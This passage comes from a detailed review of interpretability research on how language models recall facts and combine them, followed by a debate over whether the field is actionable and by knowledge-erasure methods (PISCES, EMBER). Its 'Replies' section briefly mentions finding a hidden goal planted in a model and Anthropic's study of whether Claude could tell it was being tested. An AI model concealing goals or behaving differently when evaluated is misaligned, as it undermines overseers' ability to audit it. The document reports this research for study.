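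Yona and colleagues argue that these neurons represent an entity's identity, not its spelling. Misspellings of "Barack Obama", the full name of the FBI and "Paris" in other scripts mostly led to the same neurons. But in a few cases on their list of 200, different entities with similar names share a neuron: Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the team measured activation, so some of the neurons may respond to a name more than to the thing it refers to.

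The finding also transfers poorly to other model families. A version of the same Qwen model trained to follow instructions kept the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. But in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, only 40 neurons each passed the suppression test, and only five of those passed the activation test. The best result outside the Qwen family was 23 of 37, in OLMo-7B.

### Patchscopes

Much of the evidence on recall depends on vocabulary projection, which has limits, especially in early layers. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) worked around these limits in *Patchscopes* by having a model describe vectors in sentences. Asma Ghandeharioun led the work at Google, and Geva held posts at Google Research and Tel Aviv University.

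Patchscopes runs a model on a source prompt and saves the hidden representation h at a chosen position and layer. It then runs a model on a different text, the target prompt, and replaces the representation at one position and layer with f(h). The mapping f may leave h unchanged or convert it, for instance when the second model differs from the first. The second run continues with the replaced representation and generates text. The researcher chooses the target prompt, the position and layer to replace, the mapping and the second model.

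To describe an entity, the team used a target prompt with a few examples of names followed by descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ending in a placeholder "x". They put the saved vector in place of x. With "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the source prompt and the vector taken from its last token, the chat model Vicuna 13B gave these descriptions:

| Layer | Description generated |
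|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
| 4 | Title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales (1961–1997), with a short biography |

The vector at "Wales" represents the country at first, then incorporates the words before it layer by layer. Probing could only have sorted the vector into categories fixed in advance.

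Vocabulary projection is a special case of this method. If the target layer is the last one and f leaves h unchanged, no layers remain to process the vector, and the model just multiplies it by the output embedding matrix:

p = softmax(E f(h)), with f(h) = h

The tuned lens has the same form, with a learned conversion as f. Patchscopes is more powerful because it uses the layers and the prompt that projection skips.

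The team measured this gain in four models by trying to predict each model's final next-token output from its intermediate layers. A target prompt that repeats words, in the form "cat → cat; blue → blue; x", beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens from about layer 10 onward. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens on this task.

The team also used Patchscopes to try to read specific facts from a subject's vector in GPT-J, with target prompts such as "The largest city in x". Patchscopes did significantly better than trained probes on six of 12 tasks and worse on one. On the task of naming a company's chief executive, it scored 47.8% and the probe scored 5.0%. The test conditions favoured Patchscopes, though. The team counted a success if any target layer produced the answer within 20 tokens, while the probe had one guess and, for half the tasks, fewer than 40 training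 examples.

The main objection to Patchscopes is that the reading model may supply content that the vector lacks. Suppose we patch the vector for "United States" into "The largest city in x" and the model writes "New York City". The layers after the patch include those that normally add facts to a subject and extract them, so the vector may identify only the country, and the model may recall the city during the second run. Moving the vector to a new prompt does rule out further help from the source prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept the objection and claim only that later computation can decode the information from the vector.

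Patchscopes is better evidence about which entity a vector identifies than about which facts it contains. In the Diana example, the team patched each vector into the same layer it came from, so the earliest vectors had the most layers left to process them, yet they produced only "Wales". The switch to Diana must therefore come from the vector, but the dates and the biography may come from the model reading it.

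### Combining two facts

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two facts: that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The prompt never names Lennon, the bridge entity that connects the two facts. A model that answers without writing out any steps has to identify him internally, unless it has learned to associate "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono.

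In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts. Sohee Yang led the study from Google DeepMind and University College London, and Geva was at Google Research and Tel Aviv. For the first hop, they compared a prompt that describes the bridge entity with one that describes someone else. In the "Imagine" example, this means replacing the song with one by another performer. They used vocabulary projection to check whether the original prompt gave Lennon a higher score at the end of the description. At the best layer, the original prompt gave the bridge entity a higher score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

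For the second hop, they nudged the hidden representation x in the direction that most increases the bridge entity's score:

x + α ∇(score of "John")

If the model uses Lennon to find the spouse, a tiny nudge should bring its predictions closer to those for "The spouse of John Lennon is". This happened in 64% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 61% for the 70-billion one, against 50% for an untrained network. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity (here, Lennon) but no better at using it. Results varied widely by type of question, and for some types both hops appeared in more than 80% of prompts.

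*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Tel Aviv, examines where in a model the hops take place when it completes a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The researchers tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove some shortcuts, they dropped every question that a model could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes to look for the intermediate answer, John Lennon, at the word "Imagine" and the final answer, Yoko Ono, at the last word.

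When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity (such as Lennon) first appeared at layer 8 on average, and the answer (such as Yoko Ono) at layer 17. Across the models, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases. Blocking attention between that position and the last word, along with other tests, showed that information moved to the last word mainly in the middle layers.

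This order could explain why models fail on questions whose two facts they can recall separately. A transformer runs through its layers only once. Suppose layer 5 stores the fact that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. For "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name is in the prompt, so layer 5 can supply the fact. In the two-hop question, the model identifies Lennon only at layer 8, after layer 5 has run. It can then recall his spouse only if a later layer also stores the fact.

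Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the model again, so that the vector passed through some layers twice. The models then correctly answered between 32% and 66% of the questions they had failed, depending on the model and the position. These rates are upper limits, because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. But luck is unlikely to account for all the successes, because in Llama 2 13B, back-patching the last word worked most often when a vector from an upper layer went into a lower one, as the explanation predicts.

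The evidence on timing is less consistent. If models fail because they find the bridge entity too late, it should appear at a later layer on questions they answer incorrectly. Biran and colleagues found this delay in four of the six models, up to three layers in Llama 3 8B, but the entity appeared slightly earlier in the other two. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses questions of up to four hops to re-examine the assumption that layers resolve the hops in order.

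Researchers can use Patchscopes to make a similar repair if they know where to split the question. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", Ghandeharioun and colleagues processed the description of the company separately and patched its final vector in after "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when they asked the model to think step by step. They tested only 46 questions, again counted an answer as correct if any pair of layers worked, and limited the step-by-step answers to 20 tokens. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

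A correct answer may still come from a shortcut that these filters miss. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States because her name often appears near it. The study introduced SOCRATES, a test that excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined 80% of the pairs of facts they could recall separately when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Success in one domain is therefore poor evidence that a model has a general ability to combine facts internally.

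That study assessed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so its figures cannot be used to judge what current models can do without written reasoning. Models that write out their reasoning largely avoid the problem of layer order, because once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input and the model can look up his spouse starting from the first layer.

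## Whether interpretability is useful in practice: Geva's position and the group's own tests

Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help the people who build or use the model. With co-authors from other universities, Geva has argued that researchers should judge interpretability partly by what it lets people do. Her group has also tried to use its findings to correct or remove information stored in models.

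### How much the research has influenced

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) measured the influence of interpretability research on the rest of natural language processing. Marius Mosbach led the study from Mila and McGill University in Montreal, and Geva was the last author. The team built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from all papers published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and annotated 556 papers by theme. They counted as interpretability research any paper whose main aim was to deepen understanding of language systems, including tests of what models get wrong, so the results cover much more than research on internal computation.

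Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field, and 133 of the 138 survey respondents called the work important. Among respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said it had given them research ideas. But most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it but still possible, and 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

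The team then looked at the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field. Many cited interpretability work, but 28 were not "highly influenced" by any of it, according to an automatic label from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability findings probably don't drive the most influential work. That is rather harsh, given that the other 22 papers got the label. The survey is also weak evidence about industry, since 41% of respondents were doctoral students and only one was a practitioner who did no research.

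Orgad and colleagues cite this study in their 2026 position paper as evidence that the field's influence is mostly conceptual. They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had at least one reviewer who said the work was not actionable enough. The figure is weak evidence about the field, because one reviewer's complaint was enough for a submission to count and the workshop's theme invited such complaints.

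### The case for actionability

The position paper states the shared view of its twelve authors, with Hadas Orgad of Harvard listed first and Geva last. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight, such as a change to the training data or a doctor's choice to override a prediction.

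Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a low of "could inform safety research" to a high of a full recipe. Validation is how well someone has shown that the action helps. Orgad and colleagues place Geva's 2021 paper on key-value memories low on both dimensions because it recommended nothing specific, but they also credit it with pointing later researchers toward locating and editing knowledge in models. Several of the resulting editing methods score high on both dimensions.

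They blame the lack of practical impact partly on incentives. Reviewers accept papers for new methods alone and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve a benchmark score, but interpretability has no equivalent. Much of the research also uses small models and studies the prediction of a single token. Even good methods are hard for outsiders to use, and most require access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their strongest models.

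The authors name five areas where understanding a model should give people an advantage:

- failures that persist as models grow, such as hallucination
- alignment, meaning that a system pursues the goals people intend
- targeted repairs that avoid retraining
- the design of new architectures
- the translation of internal signals into concepts that experts can use

The evidence for these is uneven. For architecture, they cite research on induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text), which influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. For the last area, they cite researchers who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. On alignment, they argue from principle that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability, but they cite no audit showing that interpretability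 can do it. They concede that targeted repairs are not yet fully practical.

Orgad and colleagues' most demanding proposal is that interpretability methods should compete with prompting and fine-tuning, the ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour. Researchers tend to test these methods against each other, which the paper describes as "grading on a curve". On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues also ask whether a finding holds across models, and whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities alone. For explanations meant for users, they want experiments that measure whether people make better decisions.

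Geva's 2022 study of feed-forward layers already met part of this standard. It tested its toxicity edit against an existing method from outside interpretability, and its early-exit rule against trained classifiers.

### Replies

Some researchers would go further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team announced in late 2025 that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely, because progress had been disappointing. The team now chooses problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well and measures progress on a "proxy task", such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have planted in a model. It starts with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to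 Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

Orgad and colleagues agree with the DeepMind team about baselines but not about the goal. They group the team with people who see safety as the only goal that counts, and argue for a broader standard that includes improving performance and helping users. Some safety researchers object that insights which improve performance could also speed up dangerous capabilities. The position paper mentions this worry but doesn't really answer it.

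David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab, replied to the DeepMind team with an opposing view in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He told the story of Galileo, who impressed the Venetian senate by using his telescope to spot distant ships, then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people can now take apart a second example of intelligence and ask what thinking is. When a reader objected that Galileo had a serious question in mind, Bau agreed and revised the text. He is therefore defending curiosity about large questions, and he also welcomes practical work.

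In the position paper, Orgad and colleagues cite Bau and say they do not disagree, since they never claim that all work must be useful immediately. But Geva's own 2021 paper is a good example for Bau's side. It would have scored poorly on actionability when it appeared, and its practical value came through other people's work years later. The two positions are compatible if actionability is a standard for the field as a whole, but reviewers who applied it to each paper could reject the next one of that kind. Orgad and colleagues do not say how much weight actionability should carry against a promising finding with no use yet.

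Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, accepts the goal but finds both proposals too vague. Her example is an auditor who has to judge whether a model was trained on toxic text, with help from sparse autoencoder features. To make this a well-defined task, researchers must specify the possible states s (toxic training or not), the possible actions a (flag the model or not), the information the auditor sees, called the signal, and a score u(a, s) for each combination. They also need the true joint probabilities of signals and states. They can then calculate how much the signal could help an ideal decision-maker:

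V = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | signal]] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The first term is the best average score with the signal and the second is the best without it. Suppose half of the audited models had toxic training, so that an auditor with no information is right 50% of the time. If an ideal reasoner who saw the signal would be right only 55% of the time, V is five percentage points. We could conclude very little about the explanations from a study that found no benefit from them on this task, because there was almost nothing to gain.

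Hullman adds that the choice of explanation method typically can't raise this ceiling. An explanation is calculated from the model, so it can only help people extract information that an ideal reasoner would already have. This argument holds when the model is known and the question concerns a particular input. It is less clear for her auditing example, where the model's history is unknown, because internal features could carry information about training that the visible inputs and outputs lack.

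Her demand is compatible with the position paper, which already calls for experiments on human decisions but not for working out the best achievable score first. Knowing that score would make negative results much easier to interpret.

A fourth position appeared at the same conference as the paper by Orgad and colleagues. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to settle definitions and evaluation before producing more methods. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explaining AI. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included user studies. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Of 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

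Deep learning advanced through methods whose theory came later, which is an obvious objection to Moshkovitz and colleagues' call for foundations. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since predictions kept improving, and that explanation research has none. Orgad and colleagues also see no clear signal, and propose to provide one by measuring practical results. This would let them test whether an edit works without first agreeing on what an explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding, which covers much of Geva's work. Their call does apply to methods that promise something to users, and one of their examples of bad practice is extracting "concepts" without defining the word.

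### Editing and erasing knowledge

Geva's group has faced that problem directly, because in several recent papers it tried to change the information a model stores about a fact or a concept. Of the group's work, this also best fits the position paper's standard.

The early results were discouraging for interpretability. In 2024 Roi Cohen and colleagues, with Geva as last author, published RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 factual edits that tests whether a model also updates the facts that follow from an edit. For example, if someone edits a model to say that a person has a new sibling, its answers about that person's parents may also have to change. The leading methods for editing parameters often failed to make these further changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, the kind of baseline that the position paper requires, scored best.

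Prompting can't replace erasing knowledge from a model when other people have access to the weights. ConceptVectors, a 2025 benchmark by Yihuai Hong and colleagues, including Geva, tests whether knowledge is gone from inside the model as well as from its answers. The team used vocabulary projection to find value vectors in feed-forward layers that represented particular concepts. They found that existing erasure methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Directly damaging the vectors removed more of the knowledge.

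### PISCES

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) turned this finding into a method called PISCES. A value vector often mixes several concepts, so they edit only part of it. They use a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's outputs, which can also split each value vector into features because the outputs are weighted sums of value vectors. They then use vocabulary projection to find candidate features for the concept, such as one whose top tokens relate to Harry Potter, and a person checks them.

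For each chosen feature, the method finds its highest activation, M, across the layer's value vectors. It then edits every vector whose activation is at least τM, setting that activation to −μM. With M = 10, τ = 0.5 and μ = 1, an activation of 6 would become −10, while an activation of 3 would stay the same. The edited vectors permanently replace the originals. Because their new activations are negative, they push against the concept, which goes further than deleting it.

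The team erased eleven concepts from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared PISCES with four other methods. The strongest of these were RMU and ELM, which both use fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. "Relearning" means fine-tuning the edited model on text about the erased concept, with the answers to the test questions removed. If the model can then answer the questions, the method probably hid the knowledge rather than removing it.

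| Model and method | Target concept | Similar topics | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report gains of up to 31% in specificity, the preservation of other knowledge, but the lead over the best rival is smaller. On Llama, PISCES and RMU are so close on the first two measures that chance could explain the difference. The real advance is in resistance to relearning, where the gap is much larger than the margin of error, although about two-thirds of the original accuracy still returned.

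PISCES also depends on how well the autoencoder has captured a concept. It did well on golf and baseball, which had clear features, and worse on uranium, which lacked them.

### EMBER

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that knowledge returns partly because erasure methods leave the embedding matrix alone. The vector for "Hogwarts" may already hold a good deal about Harry Potter before any layer has processed it. Their method, EMBER, takes the embeddings of tokens from sentences about the concept and from neutral sentences, and approximates each one as a weighted sum of shared features. It keeps the features that belong mainly to the concept's tokens, and a language model checks the selection. It then subtracts those features from the embedding e of each affected token:

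e ← e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

Each z is a feature of the concept, y is its weight in that token, and δ sets the strength of the edit. The edit should remove the link between "Harry" and the wizard but keep the link to the prince. In one test on Gemma, the edited model described Prince Harry correctly and did not identify Harry Potter.

The team combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP (which fine-tunes a model to suppress autoencoder features) and with their own method, SNMF, which edits feed-forward layers using the group's technique for grouping neurons. They tested 18 concepts on the same two models, this time with four-option questions, so guessing gives 25%. The unedited Llama scored 84.4%.

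| Method on Llama | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The 35% figure therefore applies to the full combination. Adding EMBER to the earlier methods still leaves about half of the questions answerable after relearning. As a control, the team added random noise to the same embeddings instead. Accuracy on the concept was then 76.9%, compared with 45.8% for EMBER alone, so the direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens.

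The most robust combination, SNMF with EMBER, also does the most visible damage to related knowledge. Llama's accuracy on similar topics fell from 92.4% to 76.4% on multiple-choice questions, and from 79.3% to 56.1% when it had to write its own answers. SNMF causes most of this drop, since it scored slightly worse without EMBER. The model can also lose the ability to handle words closely tied to the erased concept. After the team erased Valentine's Day, Llama fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a "romantic" film.

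The EMBER paper also casts doubt on whether PISCES removes knowledge from a model. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions, and they describe it as suppressing what the model writes. A model that can't produce an answer but can still recognise it has not lost the knowledge. The 2025 tests used only open questions, so they could not have detected whether the model still recognised the answers.

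By the position paper's standards, both methods are concrete, and both were compared with fine-tuning. Neither main comparison includes a prompt telling the model to avoid the subject or a filter on its output. Omitting these makes sense when an opponent has the model's weights, but less so in the PISCES paper's opening example, a children's chatbot that should not discuss guns. There, the operator controls the whole system, and a filter might be enough.

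Both papers tested models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. PISCES needs a trained autoencoder for every feed-forward layer, and the team chose these two models because such autoencoders already existed for them. Larger models may store a concept in more places, including attention heads, which neither method edits. They may also be better at inferring an erased fact from related facts that remain, particularly if they reason in writing before they answer. EMBER edits only tokens that appear in English text, so a question in another language could bypass the embedding edit. The tested concepts are mostly well-defined ones with their own Wikipedia pages, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. Hazardous knowledge in biology or chemistry overlaps much more with ordinary science, and damage to similar topics would matter most there.
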